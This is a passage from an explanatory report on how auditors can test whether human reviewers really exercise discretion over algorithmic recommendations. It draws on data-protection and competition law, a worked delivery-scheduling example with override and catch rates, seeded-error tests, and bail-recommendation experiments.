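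Whether a person made the decision matters less under the Act than under EU law. Organisations may generally let software alone make significant decisions about people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health. If a UK company uses a token reviewer for a decision that does not involve sensitive data, its only breach may therefore be failing to provide these safeguards because it thought the reviewer made them unnecessary.

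The statute doesn't list the evidence a company needs. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was more specific in the AI guidance it wrote before the Act. It expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. Under this standard, the manager who reads every rota and finds it fine would be meaningfully involved, though the company couldn't prove it from her override rate.

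### When competitors use the same pricing software

In US competition law, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival landlords use the same software to set rents, a court has to decide whether they have made such an agreement. A landlord's freedom to reject a suggested rent is evidence that she sets her own prices, but it isn't conclusive, because competitors can agree on a starting price and still depart from it sometimes.

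The freedom to reject recommended prices helped the defendants in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests in Las Vegas alleged that casino hotels had raised room prices by licensing the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case. The licences did not require any hotel to follow the recommended prices, and the guests did not claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

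The ruling does not establish that shared pricing software is lawful whenever users can reject its recommendations. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and the court considered only each hotel's agreement with the software supplier. The court also ruled on the guests' allegations, without a trial of how the hotels actually set their prices.

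In an August 2024 case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents for flats, the US Department of Justice and eight states alleged that competing landlords gave the company confidential information about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. They also alleged that RealPage worked to make landlords comply, for example through a setting that accepted recommendations automatically and through advisers who pressed staff to follow them. If this is true, a landlord's employee could refuse a recommendation, but refusing would have taken more work and more explanation than accepting.

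In November 2025, the Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would require RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on that data only if it is at least a year old. RealPage would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement contains no finding that it broke the law. In a separate case brought by tenants, a federal judge in Tennessee allowed most of the claims to go ahead in 2023, but decided only that the tenants had alleged enough to continue.

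| | *Gibson v. Cendyn* | RealPage, government case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Hotels raised prices by licensing the same software | Landlords pooled confidential data, and RealPage pressed them to follow its recommendations |
| Agreed in settlement | No settlement was involved in the ruling | Limits on data, changes to features, a monitor |
| Decided by a court | The licences, as alleged, did not unlawfully restrain trade | No finding of liability in the settlement |

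The settlement terms mainly govern what goes into the recommendation. They suggest the Department did not think a right to refuse would solve the problem, because a landlord who rejects a tenth of the suggested rents still sets the other nine-tenths using her competitors' confidential data. Being free to override recommendations did keep prices lower in the pricing experiment, but no adviser pressed those firms to comply.

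European law can put the burden on the firm that uses the system. In the *Eturas* case, which the CJEU decided in 2016, an online booking system sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message about capping discounts at 3 per cent, and then applied the cap. Agencies could still give bigger discounts by taking some extra steps. The CJEU held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the coordination. An agency could rebut this by publicly distancing itself, reporting the message to the authorities, or showing that it had systematically given larger discounts, but not merely by showing that it could have given them.

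Recent US state laws differ in how much weight they give to a person's freedom to reject an algorithm's recommendation. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price. Evidence that users could freely refuse is a good defence under that provision. But California also prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and there the same evidence may not be enough. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set residential rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. A landlord who follows a recommendation can be liable even if she was free to ignore it.

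### What an organisation would have to show

An unused power to refuse can decide one case and matter very little in another, depending on who has to prove what. It helped the Las Vegas hotels because the guests had to prove that an agreement restrained the hotels' prices. It did not help Uber, which had to show that its staff had done something. None of the rules sets a minimum time for reading a case, but a reviewer who had ten seconds per case would have trouble showing that she used her authority.

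The table lists the evidence each test calls for. Where the law doesn't name a type of evidence, the entry lists evidence that would probably help.

| Evidence | Article 22, as applied to Uber | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, Article 14 | UK Act and earlier guidance | US price-fixing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the decision | A person closes accounts, and overseers can override the software | Overseers can disregard or reverse output and stop the system | The reviewer can go against the recommendation | Each firm may reject a price without penalty |
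| Information | Facts beyond the software's output, such as the driver's account | Written reasons, and facts the worker can discuss with a contact person | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | All available input data and other relevant factors | The firm's own data, not rivals' confidential data |
| Time | No minimum, but a record of time spent would help | Enough staff, and a reply to review requests within two weeks | Enough to step in while the system is running | No minimum, but enough to weigh up the case | Whether refusing takes longer than accepting |
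| Competence | Ability to assess the case | Training and competence | Training and competence, under Article 26 | Competence to disagree | Staff able to set a price themselves |
| Actual influence | Cases that the review changed, or an interview before the decision | Accounts kept open and decisions corrected after review | Not required for each decision | Signs that the reviewer's assessment counted | Prices set independently of rivals |
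| An unused power to refuse | Fails if the company can't show real review | Probably fails if the person only clicks | May satisfy the design duty | Fails if the involvement is token, but passes if she reviewed and agreed | Counts in the firm's favour, but doesn't excuse an agreement proved in other ways |

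## Auditing discretion from a system's records

An auditor can often use the records a system already keeps to work out the kind of figures that Uber lacked in Amsterdam. Those records don't show what anyone was thinking, so she also has to read some of the cases and talk to the people who handled them.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a program to move deliveries when traffic or stock levels change. Each proposal goes to the warehouse, shop or haulier (a separate company) that would have to change its plans. That party has 24 hours to refuse, and silence counts as acceptance. The chain claims that the parties decide whether a delivery moves.

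### Fixing the claim

The claim that "the parties decide" is too vague to test. The auditor could replace it with the narrower claim that, from March to May, each party saw the old and new times, had at least four working hours to answer, could keep the old time by refusing, and stopped most of the wrong proposals.

The auditor should define "wrong" before she sees any results. Here, a proposal is wrong if it breaks a limit that the party could have known about, such as a driver's legal hours or the closure of a shop's loading bay. If a shop merely prefers mornings, an afternoon delivery isn't wrong in this sense, and the auditor can't determine from any record whether the shop's preference should outweigh the haulier's.

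The claim also determines which cases the auditor should include. If the program can move deliveries by up to fifteen minutes without requesting approval, those changes won't appear in a list of approvals. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The auditor should count the changes made without a request separately. Otherwise the chain could improve its figures by having the program request approval less often.

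### What the records must contain

The auditor needs records from all three parties, matched by delivery, but each party probably numbers deliveries in its own way. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents that would use existing web standards to correlate records between programs. Where the parties share no identifier, the auditor can match deliveries by shop, date and time, and report how many she failed to match.

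For each delivery, the auditor needs to know what the program proposed, what the person saw, how long the person took, what they did and why, and when the lorry arrived. Several of these are easy to get wrong. For example, the program may hold the driver's hours in its database without displaying them, so a copy of the screen is better evidence of what the person saw than a copy of the data. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes "information presented" in its record of a human decision, along with the approver's identity and authority, the decision, the time and any changes.

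The record of an action must also show whether a person, a timer or a setting triggered it. If a landlord set RealPage's software to accept recommended rents automatically, a log that listed those rents as "accepted" would make the setting look like a person's decision. Under RealPage's proposed settlement, according to the law firm Reed Smith, automatic acceptance must work within parameters that the user sets. Automatic acceptance would then be a standing instruction, and the log should show who gave it and when.

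The final result should come from a source other than the review system's own records, such as the gate log at the shop. Jarmak warns that a review system can record a rejection without preventing the program from acting.

Even a complete list of events may not settle the claim. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) asks what a record must contain before it can be used to answer a factual question, such as whether a person could have intervened. The answer depends on whether somebody had the authority to act, and enough time to use it, at the moment of decision. An ordinary log shows that the program acted and when, but not whether anyone had that authority or time, and making the log tamper-evident doesn't add this information. The auditor would also have to establish who was on duty at the haulier that day, what their accounts allowed them to do, and how long they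 had.

Janssen proposes to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases, each panel with a more detailed record than the last. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the fullest record, the theory would fail. He has published the plan but no results.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
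| Override rate | Proposals that people changed or refused, divided by all proposals put to them | Whether people ever depart from the software, and on what | Whether the other proposals were good, and whether the departures helped |
| Review time | Time from opening a proposal to acting on it | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the material | Whether anyone was reading while the screen was open |
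| Share closed by default | Proposals that took effect with nobody acting, divided by all proposals | How much the deadline settles | Whether somebody read the proposal and let it pass |
| Reversal rate | Decisions that someone later undid, divided by all decisions, with approvals and overrides counted separately | Mistakes that people noticed late, and refusals that didn't last | Mistakes that nobody noticed or could afford to undo |
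| Difference between parties | Any of the above for each party, on similar proposals | Who uses the power to refuse | Whether the others are content, busy or afraid |

A low override rate needs explaining because a record of approvals doesn't show why staff accepted a system's choices. In Poland's job centres, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could refuse its choice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that clerks did so in just under one case in a hundred. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

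High override rates are also hard to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reviews research showing that doctors override between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, and cites workload and repeated exposure as causes of alert fatigue. A doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may be relying on her own judgement of the patient, or may have stopped reading them.

The rate also depends on what counts as a departure. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports that, before the government sued, RealPage said its customers accepted its recommendations less than half the time. This could be true even if the software largely set the rents. If a landlord changes a recommended rent of $2,040 to $2,030, a strict count treats that as a rejection, even though the rent is still close to the recommendation. An auditor should therefore report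 the size of the changes as well as their number.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work, has a field that marks whether an override refined the software's decision or replaced it. Many refinements suggest that the software's decisions are right but badly expressed, while many replacements suggest that the decisions themselves are wrong.

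Review time is most informative when it is very short. If a shop manager approves a proposal four seconds after opening it, and the screen takes a minute to read, she didn't read it. A twenty-minute review is harder to interpret, because she may have been interrupted. Daily volume gives a rough check on whether reviewers had enough time. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a reviewer at a lender who receives about 300 proposals a day about customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she would have about 96 seconds for each.

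Active checking isn't necessarily effective either. In their study of errors in long-running agents, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants ran generic checks that would have looked diligent in a log but weren't designed to expose defects that gave no visible sign. As a result, they missed those defects while feeling confident.

### A worked example with 1,000 proposals

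Over three months, the delivery program makes 1,000 proposals. The parties override 15 and approve 585, and the other 400 take effect when the deadline passes. The override rate is 1.5 per cent of all proposals, or 2.5 per cent of the 600 they acted on. A rate of 1.5 per cent would be perfect if the program was wrong only 15 times and the parties caught every mistake, so the auditor has to find out how often the program was wrong.

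She draws 200 proposals at random and gives them to two experienced planners. The planners see the orders, loading bays and drivers' hours as they stood at the time, but aren't told what the party did. Before they see the program's choice, they note which delivery times would have worked, so that the choice doesn't sway them.

The planners find 16 wrong proposals, or 8 per cent. A sample of this size leaves a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 12.6 per cent. The auditor can then estimate the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the parties corrected or refused:

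expected wrong proposals = 0.08 × 1,000 = 80

catch rate ≤ 15 / 80 = about 19 per cent

Given sampling error, there may have been between 50 and 126 wrong proposals. The parties caught at most about 30 per cent of them if there were 50, and at most about 12 per cent if there were 126. They therefore missed at least two-thirds of the errors in either case, and the claim that they stopped most wrong proposals is wrong.

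The calculation gives an upper limit because it assumes that every override was right. The auditor can check this by having the planners judge all 15 overrides. If only 9 overrides corrected an error, the estimated catch rate falls to 9 / 80, or about 11 per cent.

She can also separate errors that people missed from errors that nobody looked at. If errors were equally common in every group, about 32 of the 80 took effect by timeout. The parties acted on the other 48 and stopped no more than 15 of them, or 31 per cent. A longer deadline might help with the 32, but it would do little about the 33 or more that somebody approved.

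The planners can be wrong too. If they spot every real error but also mark 2 per cent of sound proposals as errors, the true error rate would be about 6.1 per cent, and the upper limit on the catch rate would rise to about 25 per cent. A third planner could recheck the 16 cases, mixed with some that the others passed, without knowing which are which.

An auditor may not need planners to assess discretion if the software's mistakes are later discovered. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell whether hotline staff in Allegheny County had resisted wrong scores because the county recalculated them. Most systems have no corrected outputs to compare with the originals.

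### A party that never refuses

Splitting the 1,000 proposals by party gives a different picture.

| Party | Proposals | Closed by timeout | Approved | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 | 40 | 248 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Shops | 500 | 210 | 287 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Haulier | 200 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 585 | 15 | 1.5% |

The warehouse made 12 of the 15 overrides. The haulier made none, and three-quarters of its proposals took effect without an answer. The pooled figure doesn't show this difference because it combines the overrides of all parties.

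Zero overrides in 200 proposals is weaker evidence than it looks. A party that refused each proposal independently at the pooled rate of 1.5 per cent would still refuse none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The haulier may also have received easier proposals, such as ten-minute moves with a week's notice.

Darapaneni and colleagues show how to allow for differences between groups, using an invented log of 6,000 loan accounts. An AI agent recommended action against 36.9 per cent of the customers it took to be women and 31.2 per cent of those it took to be men. Because the two groups might differ in risk, the researchers compared customers with similar risk scores and still found an average gap of 6 percentage points. They had put the bias in the log themselves, so the exercise shows only that the test can detect it. An auditor could similarly compare how the parties were treated when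 moves were of the same size and made with the same notice.

The sample of 200 is too small to estimate the haulier's error rate precisely, because it would contain only about 40 of the haulier's proposals. If 5 of those were wrong, the estimate would be 12.5 per cent, with an interval of roughly 5 to 26 per cent. An auditor who wants to compare parties should draw a separate sample for each, and weight the results by each party's number of proposals when she combines them.

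She also needs to find out whether a refusal by the haulier would have any effect. For the warehouse and the shops, she can check each of the 15 overrides against the gate log. If the lorry came at the refused time anyway, the override changed only the record. She should also look for repeated proposals, because a program that proposes the same move every morning until somebody gives in can reduce an effective refusal to a delay.

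The haulier has no past refusals for the auditor to trace, so with the other parties' agreement she can ask it to refuse a harmless change, such as moving a delivery of paper towels by half an hour. She then checks whether the old time stands in all three parties' systems and whether the lorry keeps to it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats disregarding an output, overriding it and reversing it as separate abilities that must each work in the time available. The haulier might be able to refuse a move beforehand but be unable to undo one it had missed.

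If the chain gives more business to hauliers with high acceptance rates, a haulier may have good reason never to press the refusal button, even if it works. The auditor would find this by reading the contract or the program's ranking rules, or by asking.

### Telling real review from a signature

Several papers from 2026 try to specify what an auditor should look for. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They distinguish ceremonial review, or formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which a person questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. They suggest indicators including override rate and review time, but note that researchers have rarely measured override rates in deployed systems.

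Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, pairs conditions for effective review with indicators. Besides tests of whether reviewers catch seeded errors, they include:

- median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue
- decision records with missing fields
- the share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a view before seeing the machine's, and how often the two disagreed
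- the override rate compared with the software's measured error rate
- the time it takes to stop the system in a drill

These measures are more informative than an override rate alone because each compares what people did with what the task required. But so far they have only been proposed. Ghanem reports no new experiment, and Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their framework as an unvalidated synthesis. The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, which did not happen for the 400 proposals that timed out.

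Whether a lack of overrides is suspicious depends more on how many errors the reviewer probably encountered than on whether the machine's error rate is zero. Ghanem therefore goes too far in saying that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. If the machine errs once in a thousand proposals, a careful clerk who approves 50 has a 95 per cent chance of encountering no errors. With the 8 per cent error rate in the example, the chance is about 1.5 per cent, so the haulier's 50 approvals do look suspicious.

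None of these indicators replaces reading the cases. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, recommends checking rejection rates, reasons and review times, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight and also calls for qualitative case reviews. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that auditors sample the cases in which people agreed. These cases are easy to neglect because nobody complained about them, but in the example they contain most of the errors that reached a person.

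The auditor might take thirty approvals, including some wrong ones, and ask the people who made them what they looked at and what would have led them to refuse. Their answers can distinguish someone who relied on a recommendation from someone who considered it carefully, though both may have pressed "accept" and left the same entry in the log. *Learning from Disagreement* cites a study of intensive-care clinicians who received AI recommendations about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The study found four patterns: some clinicians ignored the AI, some relied on it, some considered its advice and some negotiated with it.

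Interviews have faults too. People tend to remember being more careful than they were, and a shop manager won't tell head office that she fears it. The auditor should interview her in private and compare her account with the log. If she says she always checks the loading bay calendar, the calendar's access records can show whether she opened it. The auditor should also talk to people who received no proposal, such as the night staff who unload the lorry.

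### Missing and scattered records

The auditor should report gaps in the records as a finding. Suppose the records don't show what the party did in 60 of the 1,000 cases, and the 15 known overrides are among the other 940. The true override rate could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The auditor should give both limits, because dropping the 60 cases would assume that they resemble the rest, and they may well differ. A warehouse supervisor who disagrees with the program might telephone the driver instead of using the system, so the overrides that depart most from the program's decision would go unrecorded.

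*ComplianceAtlas* lists other defects, including logs that cover only a sample of events, broken links between inputs and outputs, and entries that don't identify the software version. If the chain replaced the program in April, a single error rate for March to May mixes two systems. *ComplianceAtlas* also compares how long an organisation keeps its logs with the AI Act's six-month minimum. A company that deletes its logs after exactly six months will have lost half the year's logs before an annual audit.

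Nobody in the delivery example holds all the records. The software supplier knows which options the program discarded, the supermarket chain has the approvals, and the haulier knows where its lorries went. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that an organisation using somebody else's model has no authority over the provider. It can choose another model, negotiate contract terms, or rely on the provider's legal duties. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027 the question of whether a human fallback is real is settled, "if at all, by contract". The parties should therefore agree before they start which fields each will keep, for how long, and who may test a refusal.

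Some questions cannot be answered from any one party's log. In Janssen's example, one software agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted, but passing information from the first agent to the second is a breach. In the delivery example, the haulier might want to know whether the program used the haulier's confidential costs when making proposals to the warehouse. An auditor could find out only if the records show where each proposal's inputs came from.

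Parties have good reasons to withhold records. The haulier's logs may reveal its other customers, and timed records of every click can be used to monitor staff. An outside auditor could see the raw records and give the parties only counts, with codes in place of names. Counts can still identify people when a party has only one dispatcher, so the auditor may have to combine some groups.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation to protect the supplier's secrets. The computer that runs a model produces cryptographically signed evidence of what it ran, so an auditor can verify the process without seeing the model. According to the paper, this doesn't ensure good human review, which depends on the reviewers' competence and incentives. A company may also claim that trade secrets prevent it from explaining a decision at all. Darapaneni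 and colleagues explain that under EU data protection law, the authority weighs this claim and doesn't have to accept it.

### The auditor's independence

The supermarket chain's own auditors could get most of the records quickly, but they work for the organisation that made the claim. External auditors are more independent but usually get less access. *Beyond accuracy* notes that a public body may both justify and scrutinise an assessment of its AI, and recommends recording who holds each role.

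Independence does not guarantee a useful audit. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Darapaneni and colleagues cite research finding that few employers had published the required summaries and that methods varied widely. Without an agreed method, a company can choose an auditor who counts in the most flattering way. Ahn advises that reports of fairness tests give the numerator, denominator, interval, period and rule for selecting cases. Giving the same details in audits of discretion would make flattering counts easier to spot. In the example, an auditor could report either that "98.5 per cent of proposals stood" or that "the parties caught at most 19 per cent of errors" over the same three months.

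An auditor who uses AI to review the sample also needs that AI's errors to be independent of those made by the software under audit. Ghanem argues that two entirely separate organisations can still miss the same errors if they use models trained on similar data. His measure, ρ, divides a checker's miss rate on the software's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A value of 1 means that the checker and the software fail independently.

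Suppose the auditor replaces her planners with a model that misses 10 per cent of errors in general but half of those the delivery program makes, so that ρ is 5. The model would flag about 8 wrong proposals in the sample instead of 16. She would then estimate 40 errors in all and report that the parties could have caught as many as 38 per cent of them. That is twice the correct figure, even though no one reviewed the proposals more carefully.

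## Auditing discretion by experiment

When a warehouse supervisor approves a new delivery time proposed by a program, the log can show what was on her screen and how long she looked at it, but not which time she would have chosen without the proposal. This is because she decides each delivery only once, with the proposal in front of her.

An auditor can investigate this by changing something in randomly chosen cases and comparing what people do in those cases with what they do in the rest. Because she picks the cases at random, the two groups differ on average only in what she changed.

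| Test | What the auditor changes | What it measures | What has to hold | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Adds known mistakes to the proposals | The catch rate | The mistakes resemble real ones, and reviewers can't recognise them as tests | The mistakes are too easy, or the test makes reviewers more alert |
| Withheld proposal | Hides the proposal in some cases | How far seeing a proposal moves decisions | Cases in one group don't affect cases in the other | Reviewers try harder without a proposal, or guess what it would have been |
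| Varied proposal | Changes the proposal but not the facts | How closely people follow whatever they see | Every version is plausible and safe | Reviewers have no reason to prefer one version |
| Refusal tracing | Has a party refuse some harmless proposals | Whether refusing changes what happens | Test refusals get the same treatment as real ones | Harmless refusals succeed where costly ones would fail |

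### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an auditor places among real proposals to see whether reviewers notice it. Waiting for real mistakes can take too long. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 items contain 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, so missing one would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points.

For the delivery program, the auditor could take sound proposals and alter each to break one limit, for example by moving a lorry's arrival to an hour when the shop's loading bay is closed. The reviewer must be able to find the information that exposes the error. The auditor decides beforehand what counts as catching an error, and spreads the errors across the parties in proportion to how many proposals each normally receives.

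Suppose the parties catch 21 of 60 seeded errors. The catch rate is 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 24 to 48 per cent, so they probably miss more than half of such errors. Of the 39 errors they miss, 24 pass when the deadline expires and somebody approves the other 15.

The auditor also needs to track some sound proposals for comparison. A party that refused 35 per cent of all proposals at random would catch about 35 per cent of the errors without reading anything. If the parties catch that share of the errors but refuse only 1 of 60 comparable sound proposals, they are telling flawed proposals from sound ones in some cases.

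The haulier, which had never refused a proposal, needs its own test. If it catches none of 30 seeded errors, its true catch rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, a limit estimated by dividing 3 by the number of errors. At that rate, it would catch none of the 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. Such a result would make it unlikely that the haulier had been reading the proposals and happened to find them acceptable, though it might have noticed the errors and been afraid to refuse.

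### Threat images at airports

Airports offer an established model for this kind of test. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. It gives screeners regular practice and feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide, and many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that EU rules attach consequences to the results. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

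At one European airport, screeners detected 88 per cent of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and about 34 per cent came out as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would leave it. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images with threats among loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent of those with threats in bags.

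Riz à Porta and colleagues expect unrealistic images to be easier to detect, so the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find real threats. The rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in a certification test. Similarly, an auditor of deliveries could trust a difference between two parties, or between the same party's results before and after a repair, more than the 35 per cent figure.

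She can also compare seeded errors with the program's own. The audit of the records found that the parties missed at least 81 per cent of the program's errors, whereas they missed 65 per cent of the seeded ones. Ghanem's ratio of these two miss rates is at least 1.25, which suggests that the seeded errors were a little too easy to spot, though sampling error could also explain the gap. Seeding copies of mistakes the program has actually made would help keep the test realistic.

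Seeding can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. They hoped that extra targets would help in breast screening, and tested this in the laboratory with letters and blurred discs in place of tumours. They added images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 per cent.

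This appeared to raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate compared with having two people check each image. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at distinguishing targets from other marks. But in the first experiment, people took longer to declare an image clear, averaging 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they raised false alarms too. But Chen and Howe also describe two studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists checking cells for cervical cancer, in which such bursts improved people's ability to tell targets from non-targets.

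Feedback can even reduce detection. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people told after every item whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare targets, apparently because they learned from the feedback how rare the targets were.

An auditor who wants to measure ordinary reviewing should therefore use few seeded errors and give feedback only at the end. Adding 60 seeded errors to the delivery program's 1,000 proposals would raise the share of wrong proposals from 8 to about 13 per cent, so she might spread them over a longer period. A company that wants to train its reviewers can use many more, with feedback, but it shouldn't report the resulting catch rate as normal performance.

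### Withholding the proposal

In this test, the program calculates a proposal in every case but hides it from the reviewer in a random half. The reviewer sees the orders, loading bays and drivers' hours in every case and chooses a delivery time. The auditor then counts how often the reviewer's choice differs from the program's proposal.

Suppose reviewers differ from the program in 60 of 200 cases (30 per cent) when they can't see its proposal and in 12 of 200 (6 per cent) when they can. Seeing the proposal reduces disagreement by 24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 17 to 31 points if the cases are independent. This gap measures the proposal's influence but doesn't show that the influence was harmful, because seeing the proposal may have kept reviewers from making mistakes.

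To find out whether the proposals improve decisions, planners can judge all 400 decisions without knowing which reviewers saw a proposal. Suppose they find 12 per cent of the unassisted decisions wrong and 7 per cent of the assisted ones. The confidence interval for this 5-point improvement runs from about −1 to 11 points, so a test large enough to show that proposals influence decisions may be too small to show that they improve them.

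Reviewers know when a proposal is missing and may take more care in those cases. They may also have used the program for so long that they imitate it from memory, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. Staff who have lost practice could do badly without the program at first and better after a month. The test measures how current reviewers would decide without the program, which may differ from how they would have decided if the company had never bought it.

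### Did the recommendation improve decisions?

Bail decisions are harder to audit, because nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under a decision the judge didn't make. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) compares judges working alone, judges with an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. It applies its method to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges in randomly selected cases saw a recommendation either to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail.

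In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 people in each group, judges who don't see the recommendation release 700 people without a deposit, and 140 of them miss court. Judges who see it release 680, and 130 miss court. The number who are released without a deposit and attend court falls from 560 to 550.

Random assignment means that the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would turn up if released. If judges released ten fewer of them, they must have required bail from ten more, even though nobody can say which ten. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its total:

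change in error = (F₁ − F₀) − ℓ(G₁ − G₀)

Here F is the share of all cases in which the judge released somebody who then missed court, and G is the share in which the judge released somebody who turned up. The subscript is 1 with the recommendation and 0 without it. The weight ℓ measures how bad an unnecessary bail demand is compared with a missed court date. In the example, the recommendation changes the weighted error by −0.01 + 0.01ℓ. If the two errors are equally bad, the recommendation leaves the weighted error unchanged. If unnecessary bail is half as bad, it reduces the weighted error by half a percentage point.

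The method requires random assignment, and it requires that the recommendation affect the person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. A judge could break that condition by telling the person that the computer predicts they will flee. The method also requires that one case not affect another.

In interim data from 1,891 cases, judges differed from the algorithm in 30.1 per cent of cases without its recommendation and 24.5 per cent with it. The recommendation had some influence, but it did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the method, ahead of the experiment's final results. The figures are consistent with a wider review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, which concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

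Ben-Michael and colleagues can only bound how well the algorithm would perform alone, because when it favoured release and the judge required bail, they can't see what the defendant would have done if released without bail. But the bounds still show that the algorithm would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did.

This is compatible with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than an algorithm, because an algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend cash bail too readily. That study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while judges who did not see its recommendation required it in about 25 per cent.

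The method also evaluates each decision by what the person would do if released, whether or not bail would prevent it. An earlier framework by Imai and colleagues separates misconduct that a stricter decision would prevent from misconduct that would happen anyway, but it relies on stronger assumptions.

### Varying the proposal while the facts stay fixed

Hiding a proposal changes the reviewer's workload as well as her information. The auditor can avoid this by always showing a proposal and randomly choosing which one. The facts of the case, the deadline and the layout of the screen stay the same.

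Suppose the supermarket's program suggests either five or seven cashiers for comparable Saturdays, both within the range the company considers workable. The manager's final rotas average 5.3 cashiers when it suggests five and 6.7 when it suggests seven. The pull of the proposal is

(6.7 − 5.3) / (7 − 5) = 0.7

A pull of 0 would mean that the suggestion didn't change her decision, and a pull of 1 would mean that her decision moved as far as the suggestion did. A German bank could also use the test to gather evidence of whether its staff draw "strongly" on a credit score. It would need to use old files with altered scores, so that no real applicant lost a loan.

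A program's strong influence on the reviewer is less worrying when she doesn't care which option she gets. If a shop can unload equally well at nine or eleven, accepting whichever time the program suggests is a sensible way to save effort. The auditor should therefore include cases where the reviewer knows something that favours one option, such as that a second unloader starts at ten.

If the program shows an explanation such as "more customers expected" beside the higher number, the test measures the combined effect of the explanation and the number. The explanation would also be false in some cases, which is a good reason to leave it out.

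This test works even when the parties have no agreed measure of a good result. With both parents' consent, a parenting app could choose at random which of them to propose should have the children for the first week of the holidays. If both parents nearly always accept whichever arrangement the app proposes, the proposal largely determines the result, though the parents may be content with either one.

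### Do reviewers know anything the software doesn't?

People can follow software closely because they have nothing to add, or despite knowing something it doesn't. Schechtman and colleagues adapted their test of college advisers from one that Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Its starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

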